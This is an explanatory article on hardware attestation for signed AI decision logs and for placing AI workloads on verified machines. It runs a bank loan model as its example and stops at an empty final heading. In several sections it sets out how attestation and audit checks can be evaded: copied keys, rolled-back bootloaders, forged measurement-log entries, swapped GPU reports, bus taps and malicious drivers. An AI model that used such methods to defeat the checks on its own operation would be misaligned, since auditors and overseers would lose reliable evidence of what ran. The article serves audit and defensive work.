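# Hardware attestation for signed AI decision logs and for scheduling AI workloads on verified machines

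## What a signed log proves and what it leaves open

Hardware attestation lets a computer give a distant party signed proof of what the machine is and which software it has loaded. Engineers first developed it for ordinary personal computers, and people who audit artificial intelligence (AI) have since adopted it to make signed decision logs more trustworthy. A decision log records what went into an AI system, what it produced or did, and which model and policy version applied. The organisation running the system can sign every entry, but the signature is worth little if it came from a machine that is counterfeit, altered or running different software than its owner claims. Attestation is meant to detect such machines, and it also lets an operator keep sensitive AI work off any that fail the check.

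Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on small loans, and in March the system refuses an applicant. The system writes and signs a log entry containing a digest of the application, the word "refused", a reason code, the model version, the lending policy version and the time. The applicant complains. A year later an auditor opens the log and wants to know whether anyone has altered the entry since March, who signed it, which model produced the refusal, and whether anything is missing, such as an earlier run that approved the same applicant. The signature helps the auditor check for alteration and identify the signer, but on its own it is almost no evidence of which model ran or whether entries are missing.

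### Hashes, keys and certificates

Signing starts with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, always yields 256 bits. Changing "refused" to "approved" in a log entry produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same hash. The signer also needs a pair of linked keys, a private key *sk* that stays secret and a public key *pk* that anyone may have. If *m* is the log entry, *H* the hash function and *σ* the signature, the bank computes *σ* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*m*)). The auditor later runs Verify(*pk*, *H*(*m*), *σ*), which succeeds only if *σ* came from the matching private key and every bit of *m* is unchanged.

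*Digital Signatures*, an overview by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says a signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that a recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, so the signatory cannot easily deny signing.

A signature exposes forgeries and alterations by anyone who lacks the private key, and it prevents the bank from disowning the refusal. But the loan auditor is worried about the bank itself, which holds the key and can rewrite the entry in June, sign it again and discard the original. The new signature will verify just as well as the old one. To detect the change, the auditor needs a digest of the log that someone outside the bank has kept since March.

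A signature also covers only an entry's bytes, not how a program interprets them. Many systems write log entries in JSON, a text format of named fields. If an entry contains the field "decision" twice, one program may read the first value and another the last. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a proposed protocol for signed records of individual AI decisions, therefore requires checkers to reject duplicate names before they convert the text to a canonical form and hash it.

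The auditor still has to learn whose public key this is, usually from a certificate. The textbook *Computer Security and the Internet* defines a certificate as a data structure that binds a public key to a named subject through the signature of a trusted third party, the certification authority. The binding is only the authority's assertion. According to Microsoft's documentation of the format, everyone who uses the certificate relies on the authority to have checked identities adequately. But Verisign, a major authority, once issued certificates for keys that it wrongly believed were Microsoft's; Microsoft did not have the private keys (Cryptosmith, 2019).

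So a valid signature supports a narrow conclusion: someone, or some program, with access to the private key signed these bytes.

### How a valid signature can mislead

A private key stored in a file can be copied, and the copy signs exactly as well as the original. An engineer who left the bank with a backup disk containing the key could write a refusal today, date it last March, and sign it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of how organisations identify AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps without supervision), makes the same point about credentials in general, noting that anyone can copy an access key indefinitely and that no cryptographic test can tell the copies apart. It also cites a finding that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared access keys. Those keys do not sign logs, but the finding gives reason to doubt that the same organisations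 adequately protect their log-signing keys, the private keys that sign log entries.

A copied key also undermines records signed before the theft. Under Abak's rules, once a checker's own list marks a key as revoked, every record the key ever signed drops to the lowest level of assurance, including the honest ones. A date written by the signer cannot show that a record is older than the theft, so the auditor would need a time from an independent source.

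The program that uses the key can also change while the key stays where it belongs. Suppose the bank moved its loan system to a cheaper model in February, and the logging code kept writing the old version number, perhaps by accident. Every entry since then has the right form and a valid signature but records the wrong model version. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) bases the case for attestation on this kind of swap. Every field in the record comes from the software whose integrity is in doubt, so the signature shows which key the software held but not what the software was. Otsuka and colleagues reach the same conclusion about monitoring, finding that records are "only as trustworthy as the execution environments that generate them".

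*NovaFabric* (2026), a system for signed records of agent runs, offers detection rather than prevention, and states that whoever holds the key can still sign a false record. Abak states this too, and adds that the key holder can leave events out. Abak also keeps separate records for a decision, the resulting instruction, its execution and the observed effect, because even an honest record of one does not establish the next. An entry that reads "refused" does not show that the bank's payment system received the refusal or acted on it, or that the refusal was right.

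The bank can keep its log-signing key in a security chip that signs on request but never exports the key, and the chip's manufacturer can certify this. This protects the key from copying, provided the certificate is true of the bank's chip. A counterfeit chip might let someone extract the key. The signature and certificate would still pass the auditor's checks, even though the key may have been copied. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium behind the best-known standard for such chips, warns that complex supply chains give counterfeit components a way in. Even a genuine chip would not have detected the February model swap, because it signs whatever the software sends it.

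### Attestation and its roles

Attestation is meant to detect replaced programs and misdescribed hardware. As the Trusted Computing Group describes it, the manufacturer builds a unique key pair into the device and issues a certificate for it. The device signs claims about its own state with a private key called the attestation key, and a verifier checks those claims against a policy. The attestation key is separate from the key that signs the log, and linking the two takes a further step.

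The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. It has the consensus of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, but its status is informational, so it is not strictly a standard. It defines roles that apply to any make of machine, and four of them matter most here.

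| Role | What it does | When an auditor reads the loan log | When a bank places a workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence, a signed statement about its own state | The server that ran the loan model in March | A server that might run the loan model |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A service independent of the bank, ideally | A service that the bank trusts |
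| Relying party | Acts on the result | The auditor | The scheduler, the software that picks a machine for each job |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and keys | The chip's manufacturer | The chip's manufacturer |

Most of the evidence is measurements, which are hashes of firmware, software or configuration that the machine takes before running them. The verifier compares these with reference values, the measurements that a known good component should have. The part of the machine that takes the first measurement is called the root of trust. No evidence exists about that part, so the verifier relies on the endorser to vouch for it.

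Birkholz and colleagues separate trust, which is a choice, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system that may inform the choice. A passing result therefore does not oblige the auditor to trust the system. RFC 9334 also allows one organisation to hold several roles, and if the bank runs both the server and the verifier, the auditor must again rely on the bank's own account. Sokolov compares an ordinary log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes for itself, and attested hardware to a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an outside investigator opens. The comparison somewhat overstates the server's protection, because the bank may keep the machine in its own building, and Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible. Sokolov acknowledges that attestation shifts the auditor's trust to the hardware vendor's endorsements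 and the verifier's independence.

That can still be a good trade. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) works through a close relative of the loan case, an agency that evaluates grant applications with AI. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's operating system and administrator cannot read or change, and each evaluation leaves a signed bundle. An outsider who has the bundle, the list of approved measurements and the processor maker's certificates can check five things:

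- the signature traces back to the hardware's root of trust;
- the TEE loaded the approved model, scoring rubric and prompt;
- nobody changed the output after the model produced it;
- the file that the model evaluated is the file in the agency's submission system;
- the timestamp comes from a trusted authority and is earlier than any dispute.

With a bundle like this from March, the loan auditor could establish which model ran and on which application. The auditor could not tell from the bundle whether other entries were missing, because it covers only one decision. The proposal therefore stores the bundles in an append-only log, where a later deletion leaves a trace.

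### Before the decision and after it

An auditor can use attestation to decide whether to believe a log, and an operator can use it beforehand to decide whether a machine gets the work. RFC 9334's examples include a bank's system that refuses to transact with another system unless it is known to be in a good state, and a manufacturer that releases the decryption key for a machine-learning model only after the device has passed attestation. If a bank ran its loan model only on verified machines, meaning those whose latest evidence passed the verifier's policy, it would keep applications away from a server with altered software. That server would then add no false entries to the log for an auditor to find a year later.

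The Trusted Computing Group emphasizes this second use. It argues that a verifier needs privileges to grant or withhold, and that results do nothing for security if they go into a log nobody checks. This is a fair warning to a bank that wants attestation only for its files. But an auditor who reads the results and can impose a penalty also enforces security, though more slowly.

The two uses differ more in timing than in purpose. A scheduler can challenge a server when it needs to place a workload and pass the evidence to a verifier, which RFC 9334 calls the background-check model. An auditor investigating a complaint cannot challenge the server as it was when the log entry was made, so someone must have collected the evidence at the time, and the bank must have kept that evidence, or the verifier's result, with the entry. This is closer to the passport model, in which the attester obtains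 a result from the verifier and later presents it to whoever needs it.

### From trusted computing to confidential GPUs

The technology is much older than its use for AI. In 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed an alliance to promote "trusted computing" on personal computers. The Trusted Computing Group succeeded it in 2003. The first Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), security chips that store measurements and sign reports of them, came into use that year. Free-software activists objected that such hardware guards a computer against its own owner, and Richard Stallman called it "treacherous computing". The loan auditor wants that protection because the owner is the bank. According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, cloud computing then increased interest in the technology because cloud operators have privileged access to chips that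 run other people's software. Intel's SGX, an early TEE, isolated single processes and was hard to develop for. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the later move to Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA, which protect a whole virtual machine and run unmodified applications.

In AI policy, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended audit trails for safety-critical systems and security features for AI chips, so that outsiders could check AI developers' claims. At that time, trusted execution environments (TEEs) existed on general-purpose hardware but not on chips specialised for machine learning. The IETF's *RFC 9334 on Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (2023) later provided a shared vocabulary for attestation, and Nvidia extended TEEs to its H100 and later graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which much AI runs. *Benchmarking Confidential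 Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a current arrangement in which a relying party checks both Intel's evidence about the virtual machine and Nvidia's report on the GPU. The GPU releases its session keys only after the whole chain validates.

Auditing has developed more slowly than the chips. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. The highest level, which includes tamper-evident logs with hardware attestation, should hold up even if a company tries to deceive its auditors. In January 2026 they judged that level infeasible. They cited a test of mutually protected evaluations with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used H100 TEEs, but it covered only small systems outside production. They guessed that the highest level would become feasible in late 2027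 if significant investment began soon.

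## How a machine proves which software it is running

Altered software can falsely report what a server is running. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) calls this the "lying endpoint" problem. It covers routers and firewalls, but servers can use the same chips and much the same startup steps. The usual remedy is measured boot, in which each program hashes the next one and stores the hash in the machine's security chip, the TPM, before starting it. An altered program's hash is therefore recorded before the program runs, and later software can add to the record but cannot erase it.

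### Hashing each stage before it runs

When the bank switches on its loan server, a small piece of firmware in the root of trust runs first. It hashes the rest of the firmware, sends the hash to the TPM and only then lets that firmware run. That firmware hashes the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and the bootloader hashes the kernel, the operating system's core. Each stage also adds a line to an event log, an ordinary file that lists the hashes and what they belong to. The stages measure security settings as well as code, because an attacker can easily subvert a server with untouched software if its settings let it start from an external drive.

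Nothing measures the root of trust itself, so an attacker who could rewrite it could send the TPM the hash of good firmware and then start bad firmware, and every later check would pass. Fedorkow and colleagues point out that the TPM gives no protection against this. The manufacturer has to secure that first code by other means, such as making it impossible to change.

Measured boot records which software starts but doesn't block any of it. Many servers also use Secure Boot, which refuses to start a bootloader that lacks an accepted signature, but a signature stays valid after someone finds a security flaw in the program. *Attestation Security*, the security guide for the open-source attestation system Keylime, warns that attackers have replaced a bootloader with an old, vulnerable version that was still validly signed. Withdrawing the signing key is hard because many uncompromised machines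 would then fail to start. A verifier can instead detect the replacement by comparing the bootloader's hash with a list of hashes of current versions.

### The register and its update rule

A TPM has between eight and 24 platform configuration registers, each large enough for one hash. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers that record the boot. It can only ask the TPM to extend a register, which means:

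new register = *H*(old register followed by *H*(component))

Let *R*₀ be the starting value, usually all zeros, and let *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃ be the hashes of the firmware, the bootloader and the kernel. After a boot with these three components the register holds

*R*₃ = *H*(*H*(*H*(*R*₀ ‖ *h*₁) ‖ *h*₂) ‖ *h*₃)

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end.

A SHA-256 value is 64 hexadecimal digits long, so the rule is easier to follow with a toy hash in which every measurement is a two-digit number. Extending the register means writing its current value and the new measurement side by side as one number, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. Suppose the measurements are 12 for the firmware, 45 for the bootloader and 78 for the kernel, and the register starts at 0. Extending it with the firmware's measurement gives 12. Joining 12 and 45 gives 1245, which has remainder 81, and joining 81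 and 78 gives 8178, which has remainder 30. Now suppose an attacker changes the bootloader slightly, so that its measurement becomes 46.

| Component | Measurement, normal boot | Register afterwards | Measurement, altered bootloader | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Bootloader | 45 | 81 | 46 | 82 |
| Kernel | 78 | 30 | 78 | 33 |

The kernel is identical in both boots, but the final values differ because the last step uses the result of all the earlier ones. The order also affects the result. If the kernel's measurement went in before the bootloader's, the register would go from 12 to 17 and end at 96. A plain sum of the three measurements would be 135 in either order, but a verifier needs to know the order because only a program that ran before the kernel could have tampered with it as it loaded.

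The altered bootloader could try to restore the register to the value of a clean boot. In the toy version, if the register holds 33, extending it by 28 gives 3328, which leaves a remainder of 30, the clean value. SHA-256 prevents this because nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output. Software also can't set a boot register back to zero. The register returns to its starting value only when the machine restarts, and a restart runs the root of trust again. Fedorkow and colleagues make this a condition of the scheme, because if someone could reset the chip alone while altered software kept running, that software could extend the empty register with known good hashes.

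Real machines spread the measurements over several registers, so the bank can update its kernel without changing the expected value for its firmware. By convention, register 0 covers the main firmware, register 4 the bootloader, and register 8 whatever the bootloader measures, while odd-numbered registers hold the matching configuration.

### One challenge and response

After startup, a verifier on another machine can ask the loan server for proof. A typical exchange goes as follows:

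1. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number of up to 32 bytes, and names the registers it wants.
2. The TPM hashes those registers together, adds the nonce and signs the result with its attestation key. Engineers call this signed structure a quote.
3. The server returns the quote with the event log.
4. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. The verifier replays the event log, starting from the registers' initial values and applying the update rule to each line, and checks that the outcome matches the quote.
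6. The verifier compares the individual hashes in the log with reference values and applies its policy.
7. The verifier issues a result to the relying party, such as the scheduler or the auditor.

The event log doesn't need a signature, because the replay exposes any editing. If the altered bootloader changed its line in the log from 46 to 45, the replay would give 30, but the TPM would have signed 33. The log is still necessary because a register value alone shows only that some component differs, not which one.

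A matching replay proves that the log lists what the TPM received. It does not prove that the software sent accurate measurements, so the verifier has to read the log in order. If it does not recognise a bootloader, it has little reason to trust the later entries, because that bootloader could have logged a good kernel and started a bad one.

Fedorkow and colleagues require the attestation key to be restricted, meaning that it signs only quotes. If the key signed anything the server submitted, altered software could write a fake quote and have the TPM sign it. Because of this restriction, the decision log needs a separate key.

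The nonce stops the server from reusing an old quote, but it shows only that the signature is recent. The measurements may be much older. If a server booted in January and has run ever since, a quote it signs in March will still describe the January boot.

### Reports from confidential virtual machines

If the bank rents a virtual machine in a cloud, the machine's TPM is usually software that the cloud provider runs. Keylime's guide notes that virtual TPMs have no certification programme, and that the customer typically has only the provider's assurance that they work correctly. A confidential virtual machine, such as one using AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, reduces this dependence on the provider because the processor produces the evidence.

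The most important item in the processor's report is the launch measurement, a hash of the code and fixed data that make up the virtual machine when it starts. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022) explains that the relying party typically knows this value already from building the software. The bank can therefore produce the reference value for its own virtual machine without needing the cloud provider to supply it.

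The report also gives the versions of the processor's firmware and other trusted components. An unmodified virtual machine is still vulnerable if the firmware beneath it has a known flaw. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues) cites a dozen papers since 2022 on flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX, and notes that the fixes require prompt firmware updates. A careful verifier therefore sets a minimum version and rejects reports that show an older one, even when the launch measurement is correct.

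Another field holds data that the requester supplies. The processor signs this data with the rest of the report, without checking whether it is true. The field can hold the verifier's nonce, which shows that the report is fresh. Bartock and colleagues describe another use, in which software inside the protected area generates a key pair and places the public key in the field, or a hash of the key if space is short. The relying party can then encrypt secrets so that only that software can read them. The software can share the public half of a log-signing key in the same way. The inserted data is only as reliable as the software that supplied it, so the verifier has to check the launch measurement before relying on the key.

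The launch measurement covers only what is in memory at the start. If only the virtual machine's firmware is loaded then, the measurement does not cover the kernel and the loan model, which load later. One way to cover them is to run a virtual TPM inside the protected area. The processor's report then covers both the firmware and the virtual TPM, and ordinary measured boot continues from there. Keylime's guide recommends tying each quote to a specific virtual machine, because a malicious host could otherwise clone the machine along with its TPM and mix up their answers. It also warns that many cloud providers still require customers to trust some proprietary component besides the processor, and gives Microsoft's Azure as an example.

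### The GPU's own report

The processor's report does not describe the GPU, so an Nvidia H100 produces its own. Nvidia has published few details, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed the process by intercepting communication between Nvidia's software and the chip and comparing it with the company's patents. They could not determine which of two controllers on the chip generates the report, but users have to trust both anyway, so this does not affect security.

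Nvidia burns a unique secret into each chip during manufacture. At startup, the GPU derives its attestation key from this secret and measurements of its firmware. Nvidia's verification software checks that the firmware identifier in the key's certificate matches the report. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block gives the versions of the GPU's driver and its VBIOS, the firmware that initialises the card.

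The verifier uses those versions to look up two reference integrity manifests, which are signed lists of expected measurements, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. It checks the manifests' signatures and confirms that Nvidia has not revoked their certificates. Then it merges the two lists and compares them with the records in the report. If any measurement doesn't match, the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to a ready state and send it work.

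Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results that the company's software passes on. These include the comparison of measurements, whether the nonce matches, whether the two manifests contain conflicting values for the same record, whether secure boot is on, and whether the GPU's debugging facilities are enabled. A relying party should check the debugging result in particular, because these facilities let people inspect and change a running system.

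According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, a customer can run the comparison locally or send the evidence to Nvidia's remote service, which returns a signed result. A customer who uses the remote service relies on Nvidia to make the chip, set the reference values and judge the evidence. One who runs the comparison locally still relies on Nvidia to make the chip and set the reference values. Outsiders can do little to review those values, because the manifests give their entries generic names such as "Measurement_1", so an auditor can confirm that record 1 matches without learning what it measures.

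The loan model reaches the GPU later, from the confidential virtual machine, so the GPU's report does not identify it. Evidence about the model has to come from measurements on the processor's side. Intel's documentation for TDX machines with Nvidia GPUs describes two independent verifiers, one for each chip, so someone still has to confirm that the two reports are about the same computer.

### What a matching measurement leaves open

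A hash identifies a program but does not show whether the program is safe. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, say that secure boot cannot guarantee that signed firmware is free of vulnerabilities, and that attestation helps by showing whether the firmware is up to date. This check helps only with known flaws. In a later study, they examined an H100 in confidential mode and found that the virtual machine encrypted the content of its commands to the GPU but left most of the accompanying metadata readable. The host could use the metadata to follow the commands' progress, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. Drivers with this weakness were official Nvidia releases, so their measurements would presumably have matched the manifests.

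The bank's own software raises the same issue. An approved loan model that treats some applicants unfairly will still produce the approved hash. Fedorkow and colleagues say attestation can show that a known package is in use and unmodified, but they leave the owner to decide whether it is the right package for the job.

Boot measurements are also weak evidence about what happened after startup. Suppose an intruder exploits a flaw in the loan server's web software in February and takes control of the running program. This doesn't change the firmware, bootloader or kernel, or the registers that record them. A quote from March will therefore have a valid signature, a fresh nonce and measurements that match the reference values, even though the intruder is writing the decisions.

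### Keeping reference values up to date

Reference values are fairly simple to find for the early stages of startup. The same code runs once, in a fixed order, so the supplier can publish one expected register value for each version. Once the operating system is running, many programs start at once and their order varies between boots, so there may be no single correct final value. The verifier then has to replay the log and check each entry separately, which can involve thousands of files.

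Each update brings new values. Nvidia's public catalogue has separate manifests for individual versions of GPU drivers, VBIOS and network card firmware, as sample entries on the IETF's wiki show. A server with several such parts can fail its check because one of them is updated before the bank's policy is. Local changes can also make the check fail, for instance when an administrator adds a key to the firmware's list of accepted signers.

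Failed checks often have innocent causes. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says mismatched measurements may come from a developer mode or from unsupported versions of the driver or VBIOS. Missing manifests and expired certificates can also cause failures. The bank has to investigate such failures before treating them as attacks, and staff who see many false alarms may be tempted to loosen the policy.

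Bartock and colleagues point out that a central list of acceptable versions lets a data centre withdraw an old one from thousands of servers at once. But the operator writes that list and so decides what is acceptable. Fedorkow and colleagues give the example of a server that starts from a removable drive, which some administrators would call a security violation and others an authorised recovery. Someone could also tamper with the reference values before the supplier signs them, and the signature would then be valid even though the values were wrong. An auditor who sees only "passed" does not know how strict the test was. To re-examine March's evidence a year later, the auditor needs the reference values and policy that applied in March, so the bank should keep them with the log.

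### Measuring files while the machine runs

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) continues measuring after startup. When a program opens a file that IMA's settings cover, the kernel hashes the file, adds a line to a second log and extends a TPM register, by convention number 10. Keylime periodically collects this log, the boot log and a new quote from each machine, and its verifier checks the entries against a policy. A line added between two checks will still be there at the next one unless the machine restarts first.

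IMA could have caught the bank's February swap to a cheaper model. The boot measurements would not have changed, because the server loads the model file after boot. But if IMA covered model files, it would have recorded the cheaper model's hash in the register when the loan program opened the file. The server would then have failed its next check against a policy that listed only the approved model. Bartock and colleagues describe a more limited option, in which software on the server hashes chosen files and directories during boot. This would record the model on the disk at startup but miss a replacement made a week later.

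IMA is part of the kernel, so its log is credible only if the boot log shows a good kernel. Even then, an entry in IMA's log doesn't prove that the server opened the file. The TPM does not authenticate the software that extends a register, and Keylime's guide warns that an attacker could add invented entries that look exactly like IMA's own. An intruder could add a line for the approved model but could not remove the line for the cheaper one, so the absence of unapproved files is stronger evidence than the presence of an approved one. The bank therefore has to take retired models off its approved list, or the server could go back to one of them and still pass.

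IMA measures files, so an intruder who changes a program only in memory leaves no entry in IMA's log. Fedorkow and colleagues exclude continuous memory checking from their scope, as a problem many researchers are still working on. IMA also does not record which file produced which output. If the server opened two approved models on the day of the loan application, the log does not show which one produced the refusal.

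## How a verifier tells genuine hardware from counterfeit

Anyone can download a program that imitates a TPM. It keeps registers and signs quotes like the real chip, but whoever runs it can fill the registers with the hashes of good software. If the bank's loan server sent a quote from such a program, the nonce would be fresh and every measurement would match. To detect the imitation, the verifier has to check whether the signing key can be traced to a factory.

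### Tracing a key to its maker

The secret that Nvidia fuses into each H100 is a private key, and the GPU ships with a certificate for the matching public key. The GPU uses this device identity key to certify the attestation key that signs its reports. Gu and colleagues found that an Nvidia provisioning authority certifies the device identity key, and that the chain continues through a certificate for the GPU model to Nvidia's root certificate.

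The verifier gets the first two certificates from the GPU and the other three from the GPU's driver. An attacker who controls the driver could supply a false root with a false chain beneath it, so the verifier discards the root it receives and uses its own copy. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain.

A counterfeiter can copy all five certificates, since none of them is secret. But a counterfeit GPU cannot sign the verifier's nonce without the matching private key, and Nvidia will not have certified any new key the counterfeiter generates. The program that imitates a TPM fails for the same reason.

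Nvidia's ConnectX-8 network card uses a variation of this scheme. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the card receives one certificate at manufacture and generates two more each time it starts. One of these two contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the other contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The certificates therefore identify both the card and its firmware.

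Two companies certify keys in the TPM in Nvidia's rack switches. The TPM's manufacturer certifies an endorsement key, which can only decrypt and is used to prove possession of that particular TPM. Nvidia certifies a second key, which signs quotes, through a separate certificate authority for each manufacturing facility. Someone who stole the signing key of one facility's authority could certify counterfeits that pass every check. Nvidia could then revoke only that authority, but genuine devices from the same facility would also start to fail verification.

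### When a genuine chip is not enough

The certificate chain ends at the maker, so a dishonest maker can defeat it. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), an evaluation of Intel TDX with Nvidia H100s on Google Cloud by the security firm CENSUS, reports that Intel can derive the private key that certifies each processor's attestation key. Intel could therefore alter a quote and sign it again, and the chain would still verify. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but a customer has no technical way to rule it out.

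A valid certificate also doesn't show that a chip is well designed, because every genuine chip of a flawed model has the flaw. Outsiders can look for flaws only in what the maker discloses. CENSUS rebuilt the Intel program that signs TDX quotes from public source code and got the expected hash. It could not do the same for the TDX module, the software that isolates virtual machines from the host, because in April 2025 Intel provided no way to reproduce the module.

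Two open projects try to make the root of trust easier to examine. Google and lowRISC, a non-profit, launched OpenTitan in 2019 to design a security chip whose circuits and firmware anyone can inspect. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that manufacturers build into larger chips, such as CPUs and GPUs. Researchers can search both designs for mistakes but cannot easily confirm that a finished chip contains the published circuits, so buyers still rely on the factory to build the design faithfully and handle its keys honestly.

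A genuine, well-designed chip may also be in the wrong place. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that TDX and SEV-SNP attestation shows what a machine runs but not where it is. Location matters because researchers have attacked such chips with memory-bus taps costing under $1,000, in some cases extracting attestation keys, and Intel and AMD exclude these attacks from the protection they promise. An operator could claim to run customers' work in a guarded data centre but run it on a processor in a workshop.

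Rezabek and colleagues propose adding a second proof from the cloud provider, which certifies the TPMs in its own data centres. The verifier cross-checks the boot measurements in the TDX quote against those in the TPM's quote. The operator would then need the provider's help to pass off a machine elsewhere as one in the data centre. The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud, but the method does not yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks comparable registers for measurements taken after launch.

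The proposal assumes that a cloud provider would lose more from tampering with its own machines than it could gain. That is plausible if the bank rents its loan server from a large provider. If the server is in the bank's own building, the bank would be certifying its own location, and the auditor would learn nothing new.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a simpler measure for a network whose machines belong to many outside providers. After a virtual machine passes attestation, all its later requests must come from the same IP address. This makes it harder to copy the machine's encrypted disk and start it elsewhere. But an operator can route traffic from another site through the old address, so the address is weak evidence of location.

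### One server, many keys

A modern server contains many small computers, each with firmware that an attacker could replace. The documentation for Nvidia's GB200 switch tray, the unit that connects GPUs within a rack, lists separate attestation identities for the controller that manages the board, a reprogrammable chip, the CPU's startup firmware and each of two switch chips. The board controller collects the reports for all five. A TPM covers the operating system's bootloaders, but its quote is available only through the switch's operating system, over a different network connection. A verifier that contacted only the board controller would get five valid reports and no evidence about the bootloaders.

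Most of these parts communicate through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard way for devices to identify themselves. A requester, such as the board controller, retrieves a device's certificate chain, sends the device a nonce and receives signed measurements. The Open Compute Project, a group that shares data-centre hardware designs, specifies how a server should use these responses. The server first determines which devices are present, then collects their measurements, checks their certificates and signatures, and accepts each device or selects a remedy. The first step is easy to neglect, but without it the server would miss any device that does not respond.

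SPDM can also set up an encrypted connection. When an H100 GPU starts in confidential mode, it and its driver use SPDM to agree on a shared secret, from which they derive all the keys that protect their later traffic. According to *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025) from DMTF, the industry body that maintains the protocol, version 1.0 covered attestation, version 1.1 added encrypted sessions, and version 1.4 added signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. The protocol became an international standard in February 2026, as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

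A device can store up to eight certificate chains for each type of signature. On the ConnectX-8, Nvidia's chain occupies the first slot, and customers can add their own in other slots. The bank could install its own certificate when a card arrives and use it later to confirm that the same card is still in the server. It could do this with Nvidia's certificate only if it had recorded the card's individual identity.

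### Joining the CPU's and GPU's evidence

Suppose the bank has two loan servers, each with a genuine CPU. The first has an unmodified H100, and the second has a GPU with altered firmware. When the verifier challenges the second server's GPU, the server forwards the nonce to the first server and returns the report from the unmodified H100. The certificates, nonce and measurements are correct, but the report describes a GPU in another machine. To prevent this, the verifier needs proof that the CPU and GPU reports come from the same machine.

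CENSUS set out to obtain that proof. Intel's verification service offered a combined check of the confidential virtual machine and the GPU, but in April 2025 it did not work on Google Cloud because of compatibility problems. CENSUS therefore linked the two proofs by hand:

1. The client sends a nonce to the virtual machine, which generates a key pair and a certificate.
2. The virtual machine obtains a TDX quote that includes the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
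3. The client checks the quote's signature, measurements, nonce and certificate hash.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the other end uses the same certificate.
5. Through that connection, the virtual machine returns a token from Nvidia's verification service about its GPU, which the client checks against a policy.
6. The client uploads its workload through the same connection.

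The certificate links the two results, because only the virtual machine described in the TDX quote should hold the matching private key. But the virtual machine chooses the nonce for the GPU check, so the client relies on the software inside it to check the same GPU that will do the work. The client has to verify that software through the CPU's measurements.

The GPU's driver is part of that software. CENSUS found that the GPU's report covers the firmware that the driver loads but not the driver itself. A malicious driver could interfere with the SPDM session that protects traffic between the CPU and GPU, or pass on one GPU's report while sending the work to another. CENSUS recommends checking the driver from the CPU's side, for example with Linux's IMA. If the bank checks only the virtual machine's initial measurement and the GPU's report, it may leave the driver unchecked.

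CENSUS also found a bug in Intel's verification service and advises clients to compare the service's answer with the original quote. CENSUS tested an early-access version of Google's machines, so the compatibility problems may not affect the current version. Even if those problems were fixed, the driver would still need to be verified separately because of how the GPU's report works.

Later designs put the GPU's evidence inside the CPU's. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, the virtual machine places the GPU report and details of the machine in the TDX quote's free data field, and the processor signs everything together. That field holds only 64 bytes, too few for a GPU report, so it presumably contains a hash. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential virtual machines, includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report for each machine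 and treats the CPU as the starting point for trust.

With either design, nobody can swap the GPU report after the CPU has signed it. The verifier still depends on the software that collected the report, because the CPU signs it without checking it. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note that memory isolation and code verification on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs also depend on a TEE on the CPU. They want accelerators that can deny the host access on their own, but warn that such features take years to develop.

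Combining the evidence leaves the bank just as dependent on Intel and Nvidia. Intel's service can check GPU evidence with a local verifier, but the service still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia.

### A signed list of parts

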